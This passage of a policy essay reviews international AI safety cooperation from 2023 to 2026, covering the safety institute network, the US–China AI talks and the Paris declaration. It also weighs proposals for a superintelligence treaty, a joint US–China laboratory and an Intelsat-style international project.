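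Founders could also follow Intelsat and sign a closed charter with a set renegotiation date, say after three years. The leading countries could join without agreeing to a shared model, and the others would not have to wait for a crisis to reopen the question. Much would depend on what happened if the talks failed. Intelsat's interim agreement stayed in force until a permanent one replaced it, so Comsat kept its majority through three years of delay. A reluctant member could stall in the same way if the ban on training lasted until everyone agreed to lift it. If the ban expired on the renegotiation date unless everyone agreed to renew it, that member would probably see the charter as open from the start and refuse to join.

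## The record of international AI safety bodies since 2023

The main international body for AI safety research is a voluntary network of national institutes that has no governing treaty. Each institute answers to its own government. China is not a member, and the United States has talked to China separately. A joint safety institute would have shared funding and control, which the network lacks, so the network's record covers only the easiest stage of moving from safety research to pooled development.

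### The Seoul statement and the first joint tests

Britain founded the first AI safety institute around the time of its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A second summit followed in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists the signatories as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The UK government announced that the signatories wanted their institutes to align their work on research, standards and testing.

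The United States chaired the network's first meeting, in San Francisco that November. Kenya had joined by then, but Germany and Italy are not on the list of members. At the meeting, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, as separate commitments rather than payments into a common fund.

The institutes had already finished their first joint test. Specialists from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a text they gave it. In early 2025, Singapore led a second exercise, which tested the safety of one model from the French company Mistral and one from Google in ten languages. The models' safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English.

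Britain, Singapore and Japan led the third exercise, on AI agents, systems that can plan, use tools and carry out tasks. According to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the institutes looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

In eight months, the institutes moved from testing how models answer questions to testing how they carry out tasks. This is a mild form of the functional pressure Haas described, since testers who had learned to compare answers needed new methods once companies started selling agents. But the institutes could meet that need without giving the network any new powers. The three models in the first two exercises all had published weights, so no company had to give a foreign government access to an unreleased system.

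### Dropping "safety" from the name

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

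The network's two most prominent members had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and in June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Keeping the word in the network's name would have been awkward.

The network continued its work under the new name. Early in 2026 its members published a list of practices they agreed on for automated tests, along with questions they had not settled (NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*). NIST, the US standards agency, houses the American institute, so the United States was still taking part a year after the change of president.

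### The first best-practice document

The network (NAAIMES) completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026, twenty months after the San Francisco meeting. The document is for third-party evaluators, specialists who test models for companies and governments. It builds on a draft NIST guide, so much of the starting material came from one member's national work.

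Under the guidance, an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone break into computers should define that ability precisely before choosing a test, and check whether an existing set of questions measures it. A model that saw the questions during training will score too high, and if every leading model gets nearly full marks, the questions no longer distinguish the models.

A badly worded prompt can hide an ability the model has, so evaluators may need to try several versions. The network therefore says that evaluators should always score answers by the same rules, but may prompt each model in the way that suits it best when they want to know the most it can do. When another AI model does the scoring, evaluators should compare a sample of its marks with human judgements.

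This advice is useful and should make it easier for one country to rely on another's results, but it leaves out most of the tests that matter for severe risks. The document does not cover agents, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, or how much a model helps a person carry out a task such as making a weapon. It also does not explain how to interpret results. Ten governments with different laws and companies sensibly started with the most mature part of the subject, where they could agree, but their agreement falls far short of a shared judgement about which models are too dangerous to release.

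AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the meeting in Seoul at which members discussed the guidance and their next steps, which will give particular attention to agents. Three members also published their own papers. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of models alone. Canada's argued that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold details that could help people misuse a model. France's considered what to test first when time, computing power, access and expertise are short. A common budget would ease these shortages, but the French institute proposed starting with light tests and going deeper only where they find something.

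### Britain and Canada go a little further

In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed an AI safety partnership first announced in May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out plans for common standards, information sharing, and technical cooperation between the two countries' institutes. The governments promise regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to test them. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and they name no budget.

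Britain and Canada will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Only four of the network's ten members belong to the alliance. If the most worrying findings normally go this way, France, Japan, South Korea and the others will need separate arrangements, and the network will handle mainly what its members are happy to publish. Even allies therefore face the security problem discussed earlier, that governments may keep sensitive work at home and exchange only conclusions.

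The table scores each step by how it changed the range of tasks (scope) and the power to decide for members or companies (authority).

| Step | Resources and access to models | Scope | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul statement, May 2024 | Each government funds its own institute | New | None |
| First meeting, November 2024 | Over $11 million in separate research commitments | Wider | Unchanged |
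| Joint tests, 2024–2025 | Institutes' own staff; models with published weights in the first two tests | Wider | Unchanged |
| New name, December 2025 | Britain takes over coordination | Narrower focus on evaluation | Unchanged |
| First guidance, July 2026 | No right to examine a company's model | Slightly wider | Unchanged, because evaluators may ignore it |
| UK–Canada renewal, October 2026 | Staff exchanges under discussion | Slightly wider, for two members | Unchanged |

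Together, these steps amount to what Schmitter calls spill-around. The members have added tasks, and Britain and Canada have done so outside the network, but no joint body has gained power over anyone. The network has not collapsed either, though that was a real possibility in 2025.

### The United States and China

American and Chinese specialists began talks on AI safety before their governments had agreed on anything. Scientists from both countries met at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, in Track II meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy itself without human approval. In Venice that September they called for international funds for research on AI safety and on verifying that states keep their promises. Such funds would be a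 step towards a joint safety institute, but the participants had no power to create them.

The Singapore Consensus came from a wider group of more than 100 researchers and officials from eleven countries, including the United States and China, who met in Singapore in April 2025. It lists research priorities in three areas: assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after release. It also identifies areas in which rivals would gain from sharing results. American and Chinese scientists could work on the listed problems together, but the document provides no laboratory or budget and does not commit governments to joint research.

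Official contact between the United States and China on AI has depended on their presidents. Diplomats from the two countries discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi revived the talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former officials who favoured the talks argued that Washington would learn about China's progress and weaknesses, an argument that doesn't depend on either side wanting to cooperate.

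On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents during a visit by Chinese officials to Manhattan. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the discussion as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

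Xi then made a state visit to Washington. By its end the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to open a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that there were no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

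The channel's value depends on details that the governments left open. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents were serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Suppose an American company's agents break into a Chinese hospital's computers. Telling Beijing at once could prevent retaliation against the wrong target, but would reveal what the agents could do. Without an agreed threshold, officials on both sides will be tempted to wait.

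On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next round to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Six days after Bessent's speech, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

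Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the main result for AI was an understanding about weapons. Bessent described it in two ways: humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". A drone that chose a single target by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

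Xi spoke more broadly, saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Reuters did not report any exchange of testing methods at the summit. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

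The US–China talks have widened in two years from nuclear weapons to military AI in general, incidents and perhaps testing. They have moved further on scope than the network has, but they have created no shared staff or budget, and either president could end them. Trade negotiators and heads of state led the process, as Moravcsik's theory would predict, although the scientists' meetings may have made some of the ideas familiar. Bessent acknowledged the limits, saying that American laboratories needed to keep their lead and that the race would not affect the understanding on weapons.

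Combining shared rules with separate laboratories is close to what the substitute hypothesis describes. But there is no sign that the talks displaced a plan for joint development, because neither government had one. For a project including both countries, *p₀* was probably so low that the talks could not have reduced it much.

### The Paris declaration and the UN call

Ten days before the Shenzhen meeting, governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list.

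The signatories promised to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and to share tools in a public repository. They named the network as a body that could make test results easier to compare and more accessible to other countries. This is the best example so far of cooperation on one task creating demand for another, because governments that wanted comparable tests proposed using a group that already worked on them.

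The companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice. This adds little for companies that already let outside testers in, and it allows the others to argue that a test would be inappropriate. The companies also committed to having ways to shut down a model, even during training. That promise would matter a great deal if anyone could check it, but the declaration creates no inspectors, sets no deadlines and provides no money. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help.

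Four of the nine governments belong to the network in their own right. The declaration could therefore bring in new countries such as Sierra Leone and Bahrain, which have no frontier developers to protect. It could also create a smaller group within the network that wants firmer rules than the United States does. In that case, the American government might prefer to keep the network's work narrow, and the others would have to expand that work elsewhere.

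On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A Secretary-General can put a proposal on the agenda but cannot make governments adopt it, and the countries that stayed out of the Paris declaration could block or weaken a UN framework. His appeal is evidence of demand for deeper cooperation, but not yet evidence that governments will agree to it.

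### Shared money, computers and models

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a paper from the research organization Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a modest pooling of resources through joint funding for a secretariat and working groups. This would help members that cannot afford to take part. A secretariat would also give the network staff with a reason to seek a larger role, which national officials lack when the work rotates among them. That incentive is the source of Haas's cultivated spillover.

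Neither AISI's account of the July 2026 meeting nor the text of the UK–Canada renewal mentions a common fund, shared computing power or a jointly built model. Individual institutes may lend each other computers or pay for research together in less visible ways, but these arrangements would be far smaller than a frontier training run costing billions of dollars.

The European laboratory announced in December 2026 is the most obvious possible link between safety cooperation and joint development. Of its seven founding governments, only France's is itself a member of the network, though the European Union is also a member. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but are not on the network's list. Finland and the Netherlands signed the Paris declaration just over three weeks before the laboratory was announced, too short a time for the declaration to have inspired a project with private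 investors and computing plans.

Britain, Japan, Singapore and Canada have been among the most active countries in safety cooperation, but they are not part of the laboratory. If joint testing were an important cause of joint development, at least some of them would probably have joined. EU membership and a wish to depend less on American and Chinese suppliers explain much better which countries founded it. France could still connect the safety network to the laboratory, for example if staff from its evaluation institute moved there and brought the network's methods with them.

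### How much of this was politics?

The network's main setback was the narrowing of its purpose in 2025. The order of events suggests that a change of government in one large member, the United States, altered how all ten members could comfortably describe their work. Trump took office in January and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, under which much of the American safety work had begun. Britain renamed its institute in February, the United States did the same in June, and the network changed its name last. No joint test had gone badly enough to explain the narrowing.

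The focus on measurement also has a less political explanation. The institutes all do this work, and their joint tests showed how much effort it takes to get comparable results in different countries and languages. Members might have concentrated on it under any American president. The network's activities partly support this explanation, since it tested models and compared methods both before and after it was renamed, and its daily work changed less than its stated purpose.

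Politics also produced the advances. Trump, whose government took "safety" out of its institute's name, agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel with China. Bessent reached that agreement through trade talks, not through the officials who had spent two years testing models. Joint projects in fusion and spaceflight followed a similar pattern, with leaders starting and stopping them for reasons that had little to do with how well the specialists were working together. This gives safety bodies a smaller role than Haas expected, but they may still determine what leaders can agree on when they want an agreement.

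### Why three years is too short

Pooled development is rare, so its absence over a short period is very weak evidence about whether safety networks make it more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety network either raises the yearly chance of pooled development from 1 to 2 per cent or has no effect. The chance of three years without a pooled project is then 94 per cent if the network helps and 97 per cent if it does not. Someone who started with even odds between the two possibilities should lower the probability that the network helps from 50 to 49 per cent.

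If the European laboratory counts as pooled development, the same person should instead move from 50 to 66 per cent, because one such project in the third year is almost twice as likely if the network helps. How that one laboratory is classified therefore affects the answer more than everything the network failed to produce. The calculation also assumes that nothing else affected the laboratory, and the list of its founders is a good reason to doubt that.

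The network also has no comparison group, and its members were mostly friendly countries to begin with, so good relations may explain both their joint tests and any later project. An actual joint safety institute, with its own budget and staff, might be more or less likely than this network to lead to pooled development.

The historical cases show that early verdicts can be misleading. The INTOR workshop looked like a dead end three years after it began, but it turned out not to be. Three years after Apollo and Soyuz docked, the Shuttle seemed set to dock with a Salyut station, but it never did.

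## Arguments about what AI safety cooperation should lead to

People who support AI safety cooperation disagree about what it should lead to. Some hope for a halt to frontier development, others hope for a shared laboratory, and still others think the cooperation is worth having even if it leads to nothing further. Critics would rather start with binding rules or with joint development itself. Events since 2024 have partly tested several of these views.

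### Research that prepares the ground

Yaqi Li argues in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) that American and Chinese researchers have worked together more on AI governance while their governments drifted apart. Li's main example is a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began in October 2019. It has met twelve times, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of US administration, and has produced a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. Li expects governments to need this shared vocabulary, and the contacts between researchers that produced it, once they want an agreement.

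Private foundations pay for the dialogue, which helps explain why it survived. US–China climate cooperation, by contrast, relied on support from top leaders and shrank when that support ended. But independence limits the dialogue's influence. According to Li, the Americans who attend such meetings and those who brief Congress on AI strategy work in largely separate circles, and nobody is responsible for getting the glossary's definitions into US technical standards. Chinese participants have more influence because they are closer to their government, but their Western colleagues cannot always tell whether they are speaking for themselves.

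Ministers would be more likely to listen to a joint safety institute that they funded, but they could also close it when relations soured. Li's evidence shows that contacts between experts can outlast a political freeze, but that is no reason to expect an intergovernmental institute to survive one.

Li doubted that any official US–China framework for AI would follow under Trump, but in September 2026 the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. It is hard to tell whether the earlier research helped. If officials used the glossary to define the incidents they must report, that would be good evidence for Li's view. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for another dialogue that July, is evidence against it. The briefing described the two countries as moving further apart after nearly seven years of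 such meetings.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people until it was safe to do so, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would also watch any cluster of more than 16 leading AI chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025). Because no government is ready to sign such a treaty, Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route to it, which they call hypothetical and do not recommend as such.

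| Stage | What governments would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Issue a joint US–Chinese declaration, fund safety research and start work on ways to verify an agreement |
| 2 | Open secure channels, disclose their most consequential AI systems in confidence and give notice of large training runs |
| 3 | Negotiate limits, test methods for checking how chips are used and invest in shared research facilities |
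| 4 | Bring the treaty into force |
| 5 | Use the halt to solve the technical and social problems of superhuman AI |
| 6 | Build it safely |

This route leads to a halt in development rather than a shared laboratory. Scher and colleagues bring up joint development only when they list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban. Some of the early work would also help a joint laboratory, because states that gave one laboratory a monopoly would have to check that nobody else was training large models.

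The first three stages don't force governments to take the fourth. Scher and colleagues expect leaders who understand the danger to push for it, and the early stages would give those leaders a ready plan, as INTOR did for fusion. Waiting could weaken the treaty's limits. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, developers in four years would need only about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP to do what takes 10²⁴ today, since 3⁴ is 81. They could then match a training run that the treaty would ban today with one barely large enough for it to monitor.

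### What rivals can safely share

Since 2017, American researchers have written more AI safety papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country, though most of their papers have no foreign authors. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report this in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, where they also rate four areas of research against four risks a government would take by cooperating further.

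| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives the rival a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
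| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are the safest area for cooperation because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Verification methods do little to improve the model itself. A dishonest partner might hide a flaw in a method to fake compliance later, but the partners could publish the code and pay outsiders to look for flaws.

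Evaluations are riskier because testers have to learn how to get a model's best performance to find out how much it can do, and the same techniques make the model more useful. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some models. Tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons may also draw on secret knowledge. Shared infrastructure, such as a jointly owned computing cluster, carries the most risk because a member could use it for other purposes.

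These ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not assess the benefits of each area. Governments might reasonably accept more risk for research that would prevent more accidents.

The ranking is still a problem for the stepping-stone hypothesis. A shared frontier laboratory would need common computers and close work on advanced models, where rivals have the most to lose. A US–Chinese institute that started with the safest subjects would become good at inspection and writing rules, which is better preparation for a treaty than for building AI together. Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out a shared research cluster, and suggest that it could also be used to test methods for checking what chips are doing. But the two governments may not start with the safest subjects, since Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models.

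### Cooperation with no next step

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) argues that safety cooperation can be useful even if it leads to nothing further. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer for its own reasons and the two exchange warnings and testing methods. He would see an agreement as an added benefit.

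Sheehan's case for technical contact does not depend on trust between the two governments. American officials cannot simply believe a Chinese official who says that Beijing takes some danger seriously, but after a few hours of technical discussion they can usually tell whether anyone there has thought hard about it. Without such contact, he argues, each side will assume that the other is ignoring safety and will race harder. He also opposes trading chip exports for Chinese promises on safety, because he expects work done as a concession to be half-hearted.

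He accepts that some safety techniques also make models more capable. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he would want even an adversary to have it. In the earlier example, where risk equals speed times hazard, developers would have to speed up by a third to cancel a 25 per cent cut in hazard. A 2 per cent gain in capability would therefore matter much less than any decision to race harder.

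The two sides kept export controls out of the September talks, which was part of Sheehan's advice. His view that each government will act on safety out of self-interest is harder to confirm. For several years China has required companies to register and test models, though its early rules were mainly about controlling information. The main American step of 2026, the White House accord, is voluntary. Self-interest can also favour speed, so a government that thinks it is about to win may learn a lot about safety and still not slow down.

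Sheehan concedes that his approach may prove insufficient and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. An institute built for parallel work might not help them much, because each country would have learned to make its own models safer but neither would have practiced making binding commitments. However, this kind of institute is the easiest to found, since a government could join without worrying about what it might lead to.

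### Binding rules first

Some advocates of an international treaty regard joint research as a distraction. They believe that governments lack the will to enforce limits, and that more research will not change this. Any joint laboratory that governments built, they think, would probably be publicly funded, trail the leading companies, and do little for safety. They also argue that an institute that tested models but could not block their release would leave companies' incentives unchanged. They therefore want governments to agree on red lines that no AI may cross, and then set up an inspection agency.

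The nuclear precedent, which these advocates often cite, does not support that order. The IAEA was founded eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty's negotiators could rely on an existing agency. The European Union's AI Act is a better example, since lawmakers passed it before officials had settled all the technical thresholds. But the EU already had courts and regulators to enforce the law, and the United States and China have no courts or regulators in common.

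Joint research distracts governments from a treaty only if both draw on the same ministers, experts or public support. The Asia-Pacific Partnership was small enough that Australia could stay in it and still ratify the Kyoto Protocol. A large institute would compete more with a treaty, especially for the few people who understand both frontier models and diplomacy. Even a modest delay could matter if dangerous AI is only a year or two away, which is why much of this dispute is about how soon it will arrive.

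Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, tried to combine the two approaches in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He proposed that an international agency should grow out of the network of safety institutes. The institutes would first test models and agree on safeguards at AI summits, then monitor whether members complied, and finally inspect data centres. Countries without approved rules would lose access to advanced chips. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that the existing structures would themselves create pressure to close loopholes.

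That pressure has been weak so far, and the network still has no sanction like the loss of chips, though Belfield said the process might take decades. His plan also includes a development project led by the United States and its allies, which would begin with its own pilot, so the safety agency would not become the laboratory even if both succeeded.

### Does safety cooperation make racing look legitimate?

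Critics accuse developers of using safety bodies to appear responsible while they continue to race. OpenAI's proposals in 2026 are a useful test of this charge because the company was building frontier models while calling for cooperation. In May it backed a US-led global AI body that would include China. According to the Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report, the body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on dangerous uses. None of these tasks involves building models together. OpenAI argued that common rules could prevent catastrophes while innovation and competition continued.

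This is close to what the critics fear, since a leading developer was presenting cooperation and competition as compatible. The two can be compatible when someone enforces common safety rules. Aircraft makers compete under such rules, and few people think the rules are a cover for recklessness.

OpenAI went further in September. On the 11th, a week after the company released GPT-6 Astra, Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) reported its change of position. Days later, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three companies were considering a body through which the industry would regulate itself. On the 21st, OpenAI called for an American-led coalition to coordinate global standards, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026). ChinaTechNews'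 *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) reported that the company wanted the US government to use existing bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the former US AI Safety Institute. The standards would also cover AI that improves itself.

So OpenAI cited a safety body as a place to write standards, not as a reason to avoid legislation. But it may have been offering standards as a milder substitute for a coordinated slowdown, which several industry leaders had just called for, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026). Technical standards usually specify how to test a model, not how fast to build the next one. OpenAI's request for binding rules ten days earlier suggests otherwise, though a company can support binding rules in general and still fight a particular bill.

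The proposed industry body is the more obvious threat to strict regulation. Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes reduced demand for government rules most when a whole industry took part, and these three companies lead the American AI industry. The clearest proof of the charge would be a company opposing a specific law by arguing that a safety institute already tests its models. OpenAI did not make that argument in any of these proposals.

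Governments can also use safety bodies as cover, but only if they want to look cautious. The United States probably was not looking for such cover in 2025. In June the administration took the word "safety" out of its own institute's name, and in September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

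Joint scientific work has sometimes strengthened the case for rules. American and Chinese scientists proposed red lines for AI at a 2024 meeting in Beijing. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union developed methods for verifying nuclear limits in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues credit with helping to advance arms control agreements. In both cases, the participants were working on limits from the start. An institute that only compared models' test scores would be less likely to prompt calls for limits, unless the scores were alarming.

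OpenAI is vague about what safety cooperation should lead to. In *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China* (Capelouto, 2026), an executive describes communication between the US and China as a "starting place". The company's proposals point towards common standards, and nothing in them suggests that it would share its models or merge with a rival.

### Building together

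Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, recommend a merger with no safety institute first. They fear that the winner of an AI race could dominate the loser militarily, which would tempt a country falling behind to attack while it still could. They argue that disarmament would sacrifice too much, because the same models that strengthen an army may also cure diseases and create wealth. But a trained model costs almost nothing to copy, so the leader could end the race by giving its rival a copy.

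The rival would then suspect the leader of withholding a better model. Goldstein and Salib would solve this with a laboratory so well staffed and funded that neither country could have anything better. It would combine a leading company from each side, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and train one base model with separate American and Chinese versions. The two countries would also split the computing power for running AI models roughly equally.

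The ease of copying a model supports this plan but also undermines it, because either government could take the joint model, improve it in secret and overtake the laboratory. To rule that out, each would need a way to inspect the other's data centres, so the two countries would have to work together on verification before the laboratory could reassure anyone.

The equal split would be even harder. By Abecassis and colleagues' figures, the United States would have to give up two-fifths of its AI computing capacity for the two countries to divide their combined total equally. US export controls work against any such split because they restrict China's access to advanced chips.

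In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage also favours joint development as the goal, but he thinks it a bad idea to start there. He would have a growing group of companies and countries first make their chips and data centres secure enough to withstand the most capable spies, then do safety research together, and only then pool their work on capabilities. If they pooled that work before securing it, he argues, thieves would get whatever the partners had just invented. Pooling would also speed up progress, because each company has well under half of the relevant computing power and knows things that the others do not.

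Brundage describes one of the clearest ways safety research might lead to pooled development. In the second step of his plan, companies would try to break one another's models, give outside scientists secure access to them and agree on how much risk to accept before training anything more capable. Some designs and teams would do better than others under this scrutiny. He expects these differences to create "soft pressure to consolidate capabilities", as partners see which approaches are worth scaling up.

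But a company whose model did badly could copy the better safety methods and stay independent, which would be easier than merging. Brundage does not need to address this because he assumes that several major companies or governments intend to carry out the whole plan. Joint testing would be a sensible way for partners who had already decided to merge to choose what to build. It is less clear that testing would persuade partners to merge if they had joined only for safety.

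### Who would control a joint project?

Someone who fears pooled development should count any push a safety institute gives towards it as a drawback of the institute. The philosopher William MacAskill tentatively favours an international project, but in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) he also gives reasons against one. He has in mind a coalition of democracies that includes the United States.

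| Compared with | Advantages of an international project | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A US government project | No single country has unchecked power; partners may gain a longer lead and more time for safety | More bureaucracy; more people who could leak secrets |
| Regulated private companies | Less racing; perhaps better security | More concentrated power; less innovation |
| A UN-led project | Easier to achieve; fewer concessions to authoritarian states | Less legitimate; more likely to leave out China, which could cause a race or a conflict |

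Whether the project would concentrate power or spread it thus depends on what would happen without it. If the American government were going to build such AI anyway, the project would restrain that government. But it would concentrate power if the likely alternative were several well-regulated companies.

MacAskill models his design on Intelsat. The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. They would contract companies to build the models and ban any other frontier training in their territory. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders, so any four founders could block them.

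Voting rules would mean little if the United States seized the project, which would have half its data centres on American soil. MacAskill would therefore give every founder a switch that could shut the data centres down. "If technically feasible", he would also encrypt the weights so that they could be unlocked only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. Brundage would rely more on procedure, requiring wider approval for the riskiest decisions and perhaps having randomly chosen members of the public make them.

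In a companion note for Forethought, *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill suggests shrinking the monopoly. Outside companies could still train large models, but not ones meant to automate AI research or help create catastrophic weapons. Governments would subsidize models that improve forecasting or help negotiators find agreements. This would concentrate less power and give outsiders less reason to race, but he admits that someone might be able to turn a permitted model into a forbidden one.

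He thinks the project should ideally start fairly soon, partly because he expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, more than governments would easily put into one venture. Extending Abecassis and colleagues' projection to 2030 gives only about $38 billion, so cost alone may not make an early start so urgent.

In MacAskill's plan for the project, a group of democracies would form a coalition and bargain with the United States, perhaps after a sudden change in political opinion. The plan does not involve a safety institute, but an institute could do some of the work his design depends on by testing whether shared shutdown switches and split encryption keys would remain effective against a government determined to get around them. If they would not, the smaller partners would be paying for a laboratory that the United States could take over.
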